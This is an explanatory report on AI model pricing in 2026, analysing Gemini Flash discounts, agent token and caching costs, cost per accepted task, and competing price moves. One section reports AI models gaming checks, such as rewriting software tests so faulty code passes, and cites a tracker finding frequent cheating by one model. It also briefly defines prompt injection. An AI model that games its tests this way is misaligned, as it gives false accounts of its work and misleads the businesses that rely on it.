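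The other suggested motive is the delay of Google's flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. At its I/O conference in May, Google said that it was already using the model internally and would release it in June, but it had not done so by 13 August. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) reported that Google declined to discuss the model's fate, and raised the possibility that the company would skip it and go straight to Gemini 4. The Next Web's *Google’s cheap model is now two versions ahead of its flagship* focused on the same delay. Google released 3.8 Flash three weeks later, and Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, contrasted the pace of Flash releases with the repeated delays to Pro.

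Gemini 3.5 Pro never appeared in Google's log of API releases, which goes from one Flash model to the next until Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. So for two months after the offer began, developers who wanted Google's best recent work had to buy a Flash model. Yicai also reported a market rumour that Google had chosen to give up on very large, expensive models in favour of cheaper ones it could sell in greater volume. Google had not responded to the rumour, and the release of Argon is evidence against it.

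The delay to the new Pro explains the rush of Flash releases better than it explains the discount. With no new Pro to sell, Google had good reason to improve Flash quickly, but it could have done so at $1.50/$7.50. OpenAI's 80% price cut to Luna, two weeks before the offer, is a more direct reason to lower the price, although this too is inferred from timing.

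## What the offer did to the cost of running agents

From 13 August, an agent that stayed on Gemini 3.6 Flash and kept using the same number of tokens cost half as much to run. The saving is harder to calculate for an agent that moved to 3.7 Flash, because the new model used a different number of tokens for the same job and completed more jobs correctly.

### One run, call by call

Suppose the help desk's agent needs 40 calls to settle a complicated complaint. The first call sends 10,000 tokens, made up of the instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's message. Each call then adds 2,000 tokens to the record: the model writes 600, thinking included, and the tools return 1,400. The software resends the whole record every time, so the second call sends 12,000 tokens, the third 14,000 and the last 88,000. Over the run this comes to:

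- starting tokens, sent 40 times: 40 × 10,000 = 400,000
- everything added later: 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 39) = 1,560,000
- total input: 1,960,000
- total output: 40 × 600 = 24,000

The agent sends 82 input tokens for every token the model writes. The table gives the cost of individual calls at the introductory price, first without caching and then with full caching. With full caching, Google charges the cached rate for every token it has processed before.

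| Call | Input | New input | Cost without caching | Cost with full caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $0.0098 | $0.0098 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 2,000 | $0.0113 | $0.0045 |
| 20 | 48,000 | 2,000 | $0.0383 | $0.0072 |
| 40 | 88,000 | 2,000 | $0.0683 | $0.0102 |
| Whole run | 1,960,000 | 88,000 | $1.56 | $0.30 |

Without caching, the run costs $1.56, and output accounts for only 9 cents of that. At the January price, which is also what 3.6 Flash cost before the offer, the run costs $3.12. With full caching, Google charges the ordinary rate on just 88,000 input tokens:

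- new input: 88,000 × $0.75 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.066
- cached input: 1,872,000 × $0.075 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.140
- output: 24,000 × $3.75 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.090
- total: $0.296

At the January price, the fully cached run costs $0.59, which is less than the same run costs without caching under the offer. Full caching takes 81% off the bill, compared with 50% for the offer.

In this example, caching saves as much as the price cut when 59% of the input comes from the cache, and more when the share is higher.

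### How much of the input comes from the cache

The first call in the example run exceeds Google's 4,096-token minimum for automatic caching, and each later call begins with a copy of the one before. However, Google's *Context caching* doesn't guarantee a saving or specify how soon one request must follow another.

An agent can miss the discount on cached input. If it waits an hour for a manager to approve a refund, Google may no longer have the earlier results cached. Some software also deletes or summarises old tool results to keep long runs manageable, and everything after the first change then counts as new input. Developers can check how much of their input was discounted, because Google reports the number of cached tokens with every response.

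Developers who want a guaranteed saving can create a cache manually. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 starting tokens are the same in every run. Keeping them cached around the clock costs a little over $3 a month at the introductory rate. If automatic caching would have missed these tokens, the cached rate saves about 24 cents a run, or $24,300 over 100,000 runs. Manual caching is less useful for the rest of the record, which changes with every call.

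Reports differ on how well automatic caching works. APIYI, which resells access to AI models, told customers in June that Gemini's hit rates were clearly lower than those of OpenAI and Claude, and that they should estimate costs at the uncached price. Measurements from Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, are more encouraging. *Why Your Gemini Bill Doesn't Match the Model Names* (Willoughby and Fernandez, 2026) covers about 3,300 pairs of agent runs, with one run in each pair given extra instructions for the task and the other not. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1.05 per task.

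A version of their article posted on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, breaks that cost into $0.72 for new input, $0.14 for cached input and $0.19 for output. At 3.5 Flash's prices, these amounts correspond to about 480,000 new input tokens, 930,000 cached ones and 21,000 output tokens, spread over 39 turns. The example run is therefore realistic in length and output, though it has about 40% more input. About two thirds of the input came from the cache (63% to 75% across runs), slightly more than the 59% at which caching saves as much as the offer.

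Tessl's tokens would cost $0.51 per task at 3.7 Flash's introductory price and $1.02 from January. The next table applies the same cache share to the example and scales it to a business that runs its agent 100,000 times a month.

| Share of input from the cache | One run, introductory price | One run, January price | 100,000 runs, introductory price | 100,000 runs, January price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
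| None | $1.56 | $3.12 | $156,000 | $312,000 |
| 66%, as in Tessl's runs | $0.69 | $1.37 | $69,000 | $137,000 |
| 96% (all repeated input) | $0.30 | $0.59 | $30,000 | $59,000 |

The offer saves the same percentage in every row, but that comes to $156,000 a month for the business with no caching and about $30,000 for the one with full caching. Businesses that had already organised their agents well save less from the offer, so they will also lose less in January.

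### How many tokens 3.7 Flash used

These calculations assume that the old and new models use the same number of tokens, which is risky for long runs. If the new model made 60 calls where the old one made 40, the uncached run would cost $3.24 at the introductory price. The 40 calls cost $3.12 before the offer, so making 50% more calls would cancel the whole discount.

Artificial Analysis' cost per task reflects both token use and price. It is an average over the nine tests then in the company's Intelligence Index, weighted by how much each test counts towards the score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Terra* explains that the calculation prices cached input separately from new input, so the results already include the savings from caching.

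In August, Artificial Analysis put 3.7 Flash at $0.40 per task at the high thinking level and $0.26 at medium. It described $0.40 as 30% less than 3.6 Flash, but it didn't specify whether it was using 3.6 Flash's original price or the reduced one. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions:

- **Original price.** A 30% saving puts 3.6 Flash at about $0.57 per task. With the same tokens at half the price, 3.7 Flash would have cost $0.29. It cost $0.40, so it used about 40% more tokens, weighted by price.
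- **Reduced price.** Both models cost the same per token, so a 30% lower bill means that 3.7 Flash used about 30% fewer tokens.

The first reading fits the other evidence much better. In July, Artificial Analysis measured 3.6 Flash at $0.50 per task at the original price. On 6 August it made a small revision to the index, upgrading its grading models and adopting a newer version of a banking test (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which could explain a rise to $0.57. On the second reading, 3.6 Flash would have cost $1.14 at its original price, more than twice what the company measured three weeks earlier.

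The speed measurements also suggest that token use went up. Gemini 3.6 Flash took 1.3 minutes per task and generated 304 tokens per second, while 3.7 Flash took 1.7 minutes and generated about 340. If the models had generated tokens the whole time, they would have produced about 24,000 and 35,000 per task, an increase of 46%. This method is rough because some of the time is spent waiting for tools, but the estimate for 3.7 Flash is close to the 37,000 output tokens per task implied by the company's later figures.

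A September comparison by Artificial Analysis doesn't fit these figures. It reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash at the low level cost $0.24 per task, 30% less than 3.6 Flash at high. That implies about $0.34 for 3.6 Flash, which matches neither $0.57 nor half of it. If $0.34 was the cost at the reduced price, 3.7 Flash used about 17% more tokens than 3.6 Flash, not 40% more. So the size of the increase is uncertain, but 3.7 Flash almost certainly used more tokens.

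Businesses that moved from 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash and kept the high thinking level cut their bills by about 30%. Only those that stayed on 3.6 Flash saved the full 50%. From January, 3.7 Flash at that level will cost about $0.80 per task, roughly 40% more than 3.6 Flash did at the same price per token.

Businesses could save more by lowering the thinking level when they switched. At medium thinking, 3.7 Flash scored 53 on the index, one point above 3.6 Flash at high. That switch cut the cost per task from about $0.57 to $0.26. Even at the January price, it would be $0.52, slightly less than 3.6 Flash's original cost.

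Artificial Analysis later recorded about 280 tokens per second for 3.7 Flash, down from 340, and 2.2 minutes per task, up from 1.7. At the slower speed, writing the 24,000 tokens in the 40-call run takes 86 seconds instead of 71. Those 15 extra seconds would matter little in a run that spends several minutes waiting for tools.

### The cost of an accepted task

A business also pays for runs that fail. If each attempt costs *c* and a share *p* of attempts succeeds, then *N* attempts cost *N* × *c* and produce *N* × *p* results that the business can use. Dividing one by the other gives

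cost per accepted task = *c* ÷ *p*

The same formula gives the expected cost of finishing one particular task by trying until it works, but only on two assumptions. Each attempt must have the same chance of success whatever happened before, and the business must have a check that reliably tells good results from bad ones. The average number of attempts is then

*p* + 2(1 − *p*)*p* + 3(1 − *p*)²*p* + … = 1 ÷ *p*

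At a 50% success rate, for example, a task takes two attempts on average.

The table uses DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, as an example. It combines the scores from Google DeepMind's data sheet with the cost of the uncached 40-call run. For 3.7 Flash, it shows one case with the same token use as 3.6 Flash and one with the estimated 40% more.

| Model and price | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per accepted task |
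|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 Flash, original price | $3.12 | 48.6% | $6.42 |
| 3.6 Flash, introductory price | $1.56 | 48.6% | $3.21 |
| 3.7 Flash, introductory price, same tokens | $1.56 | 65.3% | $2.39 |
| 3.7 Flash, introductory price, 40% more tokens | $2.18 | 65.3% | $3.34 |
| 3.7 Flash, January price, same tokens | $3.12 | 65.3% | $4.78 |
| 3.7 Flash, January price, 40% more tokens | $4.37 | 65.3% | $6.69 |

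At the same price per token and with equal token use, 3.7 Flash costs 26% less per accepted task than 3.6 Flash. If it uses 40% more tokens, it costs 4% more. In that case the higher success rate roughly offsets the cost of the extra tokens, and the whole saving since July comes from the discount. An accepted task would then cost $6.69 in January, slightly more than in July.

Per accepted task, 3.7 Flash is cheaper than 3.6 Flash only on work where its success rate rises by a larger proportion than its token use. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, the success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.4%, so an accepted workflow would cost 22% less even with 40% more tokens. On Terminal-bench 2.1, which tests command-line coding, the rate rose only from 78.0% to 85.8%, and an accepted task would cost 27% more. These figures are rough because the 40% is an average over a different set of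 tests. Upgrading probably saves money on work the older model usually failed, while the older model probably remains cheaper for work it already did well.

### Why real retries cost more

In practice, attempts at the same task are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others and a model that has failed once is more likely to fail again. In the extreme case, 3.7 Flash would solve 65.3% of tasks at the first attempt and never solve the rest. A business that allowed three attempts per task would then spend $4.05 per accepted task at the introductory price, rather than $2.39, and about a third of the tasks would still be unfinished. Retries that cannot succeed add more to the cost of a weaker model. Under the same assumptions, 3.6 Flash would cost $6.51 per accepted task, compared with $5.67 for 3.7 Flash if it used 40% more tokens.

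Failed runs can also cost more than successful ones. An agent that gets stuck may keep calling tools until it reaches a limit, and the last calls of a run are the most expensive. Some failures also leave mistakes to clean up that running the task again doesn't undo, such as a refund the agent sent to the wrong customer.

Checking the results also costs money, and may cost far more than the tokens. Suppose a developer who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each result. That adds $10 to every attempt, successful or not. An accepted task then costs $23.79 on 3.6 Flash at the introductory price and $18.66 on 3.7 Flash, even if 3.7 Flash uses 40% more tokens. Doubling the token price in January raises the 3.7 Flash cost by 18%, to $22.00. For a business that reviews everything by hand, the model's success rate matters more than Google's discount.

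Businesses that don't check every result need a model that is consistently right. Artificial Analysis tests this by giving models five attempts at each of a set of questions about spreadsheets and documents. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest score in August, succeeding in all five attempts on 60% of the questions.

Google wrote in its announcement that 3.7 Flash needed "less manual oversight and fewer retries" and that early customers were getting much better results at a low cost, but it named no customers and gave no figures for retries or bills. The day after the launch, Yicai quoted an unnamed developer who said the low price made it possible to load an entire codebase and have the model restructure it without ruining the budget. That depends on caching, since sending a 500,000-token codebase once costs 37.5 cents, but an agent that sent it 40 times would incur $15 in input charges without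 caching and $1.84 with it. Neither Google nor Yicai gives an example of a business's bill before and after 13 August, so the best evidence on costs comes from benchmarks.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash used more tokens at the same price

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September at the same introductory price as 3.7 Flash. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google attributed the model's better results to a design choice that has it take extra reasoning steps and call tools repeatedly on complex tasks.

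Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* warns that the model may use more tokens, especially at higher thinking levels. It recommends a lower level or 3.7 Flash if efficiency matters most.

Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) puts the model's cost at $0.58 per task at the high level, 45% more than the $0.40 it measured for 3.7 Flash. Output rose by 30%, to 48,000 tokens per task, and the model took more turns on the agent tests. At $3.75 per million tokens, that output cost 18 cents, only about 4 cents more than 3.7 Flash's. The other 14 cents of the increase seem to have come from input, as in the 40-call example, where every added turn resends the record.

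The comparison changes when it includes all the thinking levels. The scores below all come from the version of the index that Artificial Analysis used from 6 August to 4 September.

| Model and thinking level | Index score | Cost per task, introductory price | Cost per task, January price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Flash, low | 51 | $0.16 | $0.32 |
| 3.8 Flash, low | 52 | $0.24 | $0.48 |
| 3.7 Flash, medium | 53 | $0.26 | $0.52 |
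| 3.7 Flash, high | 56 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| 3.8 Flash, medium | 57 | $0.41 | $0.82 |
| 3.8 Flash, high | 59 | $0.58 | $1.16 |

At the same thinking level, Gemini 3.8 Flash costs 45% to 58% more than 3.7 Flash. At the same cost, the two models score about the same. For example, 3.8 Flash at medium costs one cent more than 3.7 Flash at high and scores one point higher. 3.8 Flash is therefore about as efficient, but it does more work at each thinking level.

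Google switched 3.7 Flash's API traffic to 3.8 Flash, so businesses could end up paying for the new model without choosing it. At the default medium level, the average cost of these benchmark tasks would have risen from $0.26 to $0.41, even though the price per token didn't change. Switching to low would have reduced the cost to $0.24, but with a score one index point below that of 3.7 Flash at medium. Google's advice to keep 3.7 Flash for efficiency was still useful on Google Cloud, where the model remained on sale.

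A later set of measurements shows a larger gap. Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Flash Costs 57% More to Run Than 3.7 Flash* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that Artificial Analysis paid $1,077.95 to run its whole index on 3.8 Flash and $687.92 on 3.7 Flash, both at the high level. The newer model produced 77% more output tokens (140 million against 79 million) and scored 47 points against 45.

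These scores come from a new version of the index, so they can't be compared with the 59 and 56 from early September. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a science test that had become too easy and added two harder tests of office work and long documents, so the lower scores don't mean that either model got worse.

Digital Matters attributes the higher bill to output volume, but output accounts for only 59% of the extra $390. At $3.75 per million tokens, the output cost $525 on 3.8 Flash and $296 on 3.7 Flash, a difference of $229. The other $161 must have come from input, so a developer who limited only the length of the model's replies would miss about two fifths of the increase.

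The cost per task also depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. In September, 3.8 Flash at medium cost $0.41 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Gemini 3.8 Flash (Medium)* gives $6.26 on a later version of the index, about 15 times as much for the same model at the same price per token. The time per task at high rose from 2.5 minutes to 16, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. These figures are useful for comparing models on the same version of the index, but a business setting a budget has to measure its own tasks.

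Whether the extra work in 3.8 Flash pays for itself again depends on the success rate. Google reported a DeepSWE score of 73.7% for the model (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity*). That is 13% higher than 3.7 Flash's score, but each attempt cost 45% more on the September index, so an accepted task costs 28% more in tokens. If each attempt also needs a $10 review, however, an accepted task costs about 10% less with 3.8 Flash, because there are fewer bad results to review.

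### When a finished task is not acceptable

These calculations count a task as done when it passes the check. A model that cheats can pass without doing the work, for instance by rewriting a software test so that faulty code gets through. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, it found that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

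Google had cited Gray Swan's tests when it launched 3.8 Flash, but as evidence of the model's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A model can resist such attacks well and still cheat on its own tasks.

Gray Swan's scenarios are not a sample of ordinary business work, so a help desk shouldn't expect 62.8% of its completed cases to be false. The result also applies only to 3.8 Flash. Google built that model on 3.7 Flash, but the result doesn't show how often the older model cheats.

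Even a much lower rate of fake results would raise the cost per accepted task. Suppose an agent costs $0.69 a run and passes its automatic check 70% of the time, so each accepted task appears to cost $0.99. If a fifth of the results that passed are fake, the real cost is $1.23, plus the cost of finding and repairing the fakes.

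## Price competition among fast models after the offer

The offer put Gemini 3.7 Flash's price in the middle of the market. Four of the models below cost at most half as much per call, and four cost 1.5 to 2.8 times as much. The table lists mid-August prices, before DeepSeek's increase took effect. It also shows the cost of the uncached help-desk call (20,000 tokens in, 2,000 out) and each model's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

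| Model | Input/output price | Example call | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14/$0.28 | $0.0034 | 50 (older version) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20/$1.20 | $0.0064 | 51 (older version) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.435/$0.87 | $0.010 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30/$2.50 | $0.011 | — |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75/$3.75 | $0.0225 | 56 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $1.25/$4.25 | $0.0335 | 57 |
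| Grok 4.6 | about $2/$6 | about $0.052 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2/$10 | $0.060 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2/$12 | $0.064 | 57 |

The DeepSeek prices come from *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* by Zieminski (2026), who checked them against the company's documentation on 5 August. The price of Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is inferred from the models before and after it. Its successor cost $2/$6 in September, and AnotherWrapper's *Artificial Analysis Index* (2026) gives $8 as the sum of its predecessor's two prices. The scores for Luna and V4 Flash may be a little low because they predate the index revision of 6 August, after which Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 52 instead of 50.

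Every cheaper model with a score ranked below 3.7 Flash. Among the more expensive models, only Sonnet 5 did. Buyers who needed a score in the mid-50s therefore had good reason to consider Flash, but those who could accept about 50 could pay far less for another model.

Token prices overstate Google's advantage over Terra. At each model's lowest reasoning level, Artificial Analysis measured a cost per task of $0.10 for Terra and $0.16 for 3.7 Flash. In July, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that at every Terra setting, either Luna or Sol, also from OpenAI, gave at least as good a result for the money. Flash compared better with Grok 4.6. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Grok 4.6*, Grok cost $0.25 per task at its low level and produced 55 tokens per second at its "xhigh" level, while Flash produced 281 at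 medium.

### DeepSeek's increase

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download the weights of its V4 models (the parameters set by training) and run them on their own hardware, and it also sells access through an API. On 6 August it warned customers of a large price increase, as TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026) reported. It published the figures on 13 August, the day of Google's offer.

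DeepSeek's new rates began at midnight Beijing time on 17 August. It charges a peak rate from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00, and half that rate for the rest of the day. The last row for each model shows the 40-call help-desk run with full caching, which costs $0.296 on 3.7 Flash at the introductory price.

| Charge | Before | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, new input | $0.14 | $0.22 | $0.44 |
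| V4 Flash, cached input | $0.0028 | $0.007 | $0.014 |
| V4 Flash, output | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4 Flash, 40-call run | $0.024 | $0.048 | $0.097 |
| V4 Pro, new input | $0.435 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4 Pro, cached input | $0.0036 | $0.022 | $0.044 |
| V4 Pro, output | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |
| V4 Pro, 40-call run | $0.066 | $0.147 | $0.294 |

Most headlines quoted the output price, but the cached rate rose more. On V4 Pro it rose twelvefold at peak, as Yicai also calculated from the yuan prices. This affects agents most because nearly all their input is repeated. Before the increase, the 40-call run cost less than a quarter as much on V4 Pro as on 3.7 Flash. At the new peak rate the two cost almost exactly the same, and Flash had the higher index score.

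DeepSeek's peak hours fall entirely outside the working day in New York and San Francisco, so a US help desk that paid DeepSeek directly could still run its agent on V4 Pro during the day for half the price of Flash. Customers of some resellers lost this advantage. APIYI (2026), for example, told its customers that it would bill both V4 models at the peak rate around the clock.

DeepSeek said it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). It also said the two rates would let customers schedule their work more flexibly (DeepSeek, 2026). The price halves outside Chinese office hours, which suggests that the company was short of computing capacity at busy times. Rai points to another pressure on DeepSeek, which was raising money and preparing for a stock market listing. Its founder would have to meet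 investors' expectations for the first time.

Some developers told Yicai that V4 Pro was no longer good value at peak prices. Others hoped that a plentiful supply of Huawei's new Ascend chips would let DeepSeek cut its prices again. According to the Miami Herald, which cited Reuters, DeepSeek had earlier said that V4 Pro would become much cheaper once systems built on the Ascend 950 shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year.

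### OpenAI's temporary cut to GPT-5.6 Sol

On 21 August OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, from $5/$30 to $4/$20 for three months. VeitB (2026) announced the cut on OpenAI's developer forum in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* and linked it to improving efficiency. The price of the example call fell from 16 cents to 12, still more than five times its price on 3.7 Flash.

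Reuters' *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for frontier GPT-5.6 Sol model* (2026) placed OpenAI's cut in the context of growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the closer comparison, cost $5/$25. Sol had been more expensive than Opus 5 on output, but the cut made it cheaper on both input and output.

A forum user asked what would happen after three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* promised the lower price "at least through November 21, 2026", which left room for an extension. Another user expected the old price to return, but said everyone might be talking about a new model by November. That user also complained that OpenAI had not changed the price of an existing model since 2022, and that software for estimating bills now had to keep up with changing prices.

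OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September at $2/$10, half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the end of the promotion mattered only to customers who had stayed on the older model. It is unclear what they paid after 21 November. The nearest evidence comes from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many providers. overfeed.news' *OpenAI raises prices for GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss-20b on OpenRouter* (2026) recorded a rise to $4.40/$22 there on 16 November, five days before the promotion could end.

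Input and output prices both rose by exactly 10%, which looks more like a surcharge for a particular way of hosting the model than a return to the original price. A return would have added 25% to input and 50% to output. A related version, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, was still at $4/$20 on OpenRouter that day.

### Prices in September and after

Prices changed several times in September, including when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) compared the prices of about 20 models on 22 September. The table compares the relevant prices with those from late August, using DeepSeek's off-peak rates.

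| Late August | Example call | 22 September | Input/output price | Example call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.0057 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15/$0.60 | $0.0042 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.0064 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.0030 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.0225 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75/$3.75 | $0.0225 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $0.0335 | Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25/$4.25 | $0.0335 |
| Grok 4.6 | about $0.052 | Grok 4.7 | $2/$6 | $0.052 |
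| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.060 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2/$10 | $0.060 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.12 | GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | $0.060 |

Before Google's offer, the example call cost seven times as much on Gemini 3.7 Flash as on Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model. The offer reduced that ratio to three and a half, but GPT-6 Luna raised it to seven and a half.

Flash's price advantage over more capable models also shrank. In mid-August the example call cost seven times as much on Sol as on 3.7 Flash, but by late September it cost less than three times as much. Woolf called GPT-6 Sol a dud, but on 29 September OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which he found comparable to the company's much more expensive flagship, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol kept its predecessor's prices of $2 for input and $10 for output.

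DeepSeek reversed part of its August increase with its new model, V4.1 Flash. At off-peak times, the model cost almost the same for input as V4 Flash had before the increase, but twice as much for output. By then, other Chinese companies were also offering low prices. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost $0.14/$0.28, the same as V4 Flash until August. A limited-time promotion like Google's cut the price of LongCat-2.0 from $0.75/$2.95 to $0.30/$1.20.

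Providers also competed on the price of cached input. On 1 September, Anthropic cut that price by 75% for its flagship, Claude Fable 5.1, and left the model's other prices unchanged. Woolf estimated that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper for coding agents, because cached input accounts for 96% to 99% of their token spending. That share seems too high for many agents. On the 40-call run, cached input is 96% of the input tokens but only 47% of the bill at the old Fable prices, so the cut lowers the bill by 36%.

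OpenAI then halved the cached input price on GPT-6.1 Sol to 5% of the input price. Google still charged 10% for cached input on its discounted Flash models. If Google had matched OpenAI, the 40-call run on 3.7 Flash would have cost 23 cents instead of 30.

Not every cheap model became cheaper in the autumn. The price of gpt-oss-20b on OpenRouter more than doubled, from $0.03/$0.13 to $0.075/$0.30, according to the same overfeed.news report. OpenAI made this small model, but other companies can download its weights for free and host it, so the increase may have been a host's decision. Google's new models didn't push prices down either, since the cheapest Gemini 4 model launched at twice Flash's introductory price.

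### Whether Google's offer moved its rivals

The order of events rules out Google as the cause of several changes. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices for their fast and mid-range models before 13 August, and *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) was already describing a price war on 3 August. DeepSeek gave its warning a week before the offer and then raised its prices. China Securities Journal published the new DeepSeek rates in *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价* (2026) at 4:49 a.m. California time, so DeepSeek can hardly have been responding to Google.

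The cut to Sol is a better candidate for a response to Google's offer. It came eight days later and was also temporary. 3.7 Flash had just beaten Sol on Artificial Analysis' test of business workflows, at about a seventh of the price per token. CCTV News, the news service of China's state broadcaster, mentioned the two cuts together as signs of growing price competition in *部分美国人工智能公司下调大模型使用价格* (2026), but it reported that the cause was pressure from Chinese companies. But OpenAI's notice doesn't mention Google, and a customer choosing a flagship would more likely compare Sol with Opus 5 than with 3.7 Flash.

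Meta, xAI and Anthropic had the most reason to respond to Google's offer, because they sold models with similar scores at higher prices. None of them changed its standard rates for those models between mid-August and 22 September, if the inferred price for Grok 4.6 is right, though by then Meta had a separate "Contributor" rate of $0.10/$0.20 for Muse Spark, the lowest in Franzen's comparison. Most of the movement was at the cheapest end, where Google's offer didn't compete, and at the top.

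The offer may still have had some influence. Companies plan prices weeks ahead and seldom explain them fully, and OpenAI may have priced GPT-6 Sol with Flash as well as Sonnet 5 in mind. But no rival appears to have named Google as a reason for changing its prices. Woolf sees a clear tit-for-tat between OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions Google only as one of many companies that could offer a substitute.

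### Pressure from cheap Chinese models

Most news reports attributed the American price cuts to Chinese competition. The *Financial Times* reported on 14 August, using data from the analysis company Silicon Data, that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were making large cuts to compete with cheaper Chinese models. *미국 AI 기업들, 사용료 파격 인하…중국산 저가 공세에 '맞불'* (최, 2026) summarised the story for Korean readers. *多家美企密集宣布：降价* (CCTV Finance, 2026) listed Google's offer among the American price cuts and mentioned the view that open models had forced the cuts.

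The evidence is strongest for Luna. A chart that Willison reproduced shows an updated DeepSeek V4 Flash scoring 50 on the index at about 2.8 cents per task, when models of similar ability cost ten times as much. Luna was about as capable but launched at a much higher price. OpenAI evidently saw DeepSeek as a competitor, since it included DeepSeek in its own chart of quality against cost per task. Woolf noticed from that chart that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the 80% cut.

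DeepSeek's downloadable weights add to the pressure on prices because any company with suitable hardware can offer the same models for less than DeepSeek charges. Woolf argues that providers have little to protect their prices because developers can now switch models by changing a setting.

OpenAI halved Luna's price again five weeks after DeepSeek raised its own prices on 17 August, which suggests that DeepSeek's low prices had not forced the American cuts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because V4 Flash remained cheap after the increase. At peak rates, each type of token cost three to five times as much as before, so the 2.8-cent task would have cost 9 to 14 cents. 3.7 Flash cost 16 cents per task at its lowest thinking level. Xiaomi was also still selling at DeepSeek's old price.

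### The falling cost of running models

Providers themselves prefer to credit efficiency. OpenAI told Franzen that better caching and inference (running a trained model) had allowed it to lower prices with GPT-6. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needed less computing power than Opus 5 and that its price reflected this. OpenAI had also claimed in July that Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task.

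That is close to an independent estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Its *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves about every three months.

This trend explains why prices fall over a year, but not why they fell so suddenly in the summer of 2026. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks after release, while the trend would lower costs by about 14% in that time. Google halved the price of 3.6 Flash after 23 days, compared with a 15% fall under the trend. What users pay for a given score also depends on the provider's profit margin, so price competition may have caused part of the fall that Epoch AI measured.

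### Selling below cost

A company can also sell at a loss to win customers, and there is some evidence that Chinese companies have done so. The investor Tunguz cites Alibaba Cloud's cuts of up to 97% to some of its model prices, and the $1.1 billion that Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent spent on AI subsidies around Chinese New Year in 2026. In June, herman-thoughts.pages.dev's *The Real Cost of an AI Token* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek was probably not making a profit on V4 Flash, and suggested that trading profits from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, might be covering the difference. The price increase two months later is consistent with that estimate, but a chip shortage would explain it equally well.

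Little is known about the American companies' margins on individual models, but the size of the cuts sets some limits. Assuming that OpenAI's reported 20% saving on serving costs applied to Luna, the price after the 80% cut covers the cost of serving only if that cost was originally no more than a quarter of the launch price:

- serving cost after the saving: 0.8 × original cost
- new price: 0.2 × launch price
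- to break even: original cost ≤ 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 25% of the launch price

So either OpenAI had a margin of at least 75% on Luna at launch, or the cost of running Luna has fallen by much more than the published saving, or OpenAI now sells it at a loss. Similarly, if Google's introductory price for 3.7 Flash covers the cost of serving it, that cost is at most half the January price. These margins exclude training costs.

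A company that sells at a loss to attract customers needs to be able to raise the price later. Google's offer includes such an increase, with the price doubling in January. OpenAI told Franzen that its prices for GPT-6 Sol and Luna were permanent, and Anthropic dropped its planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Those decisions suggest both companies expect to keep the lower prices, although a "permanent" price means less when a model may be replaced within weeks.

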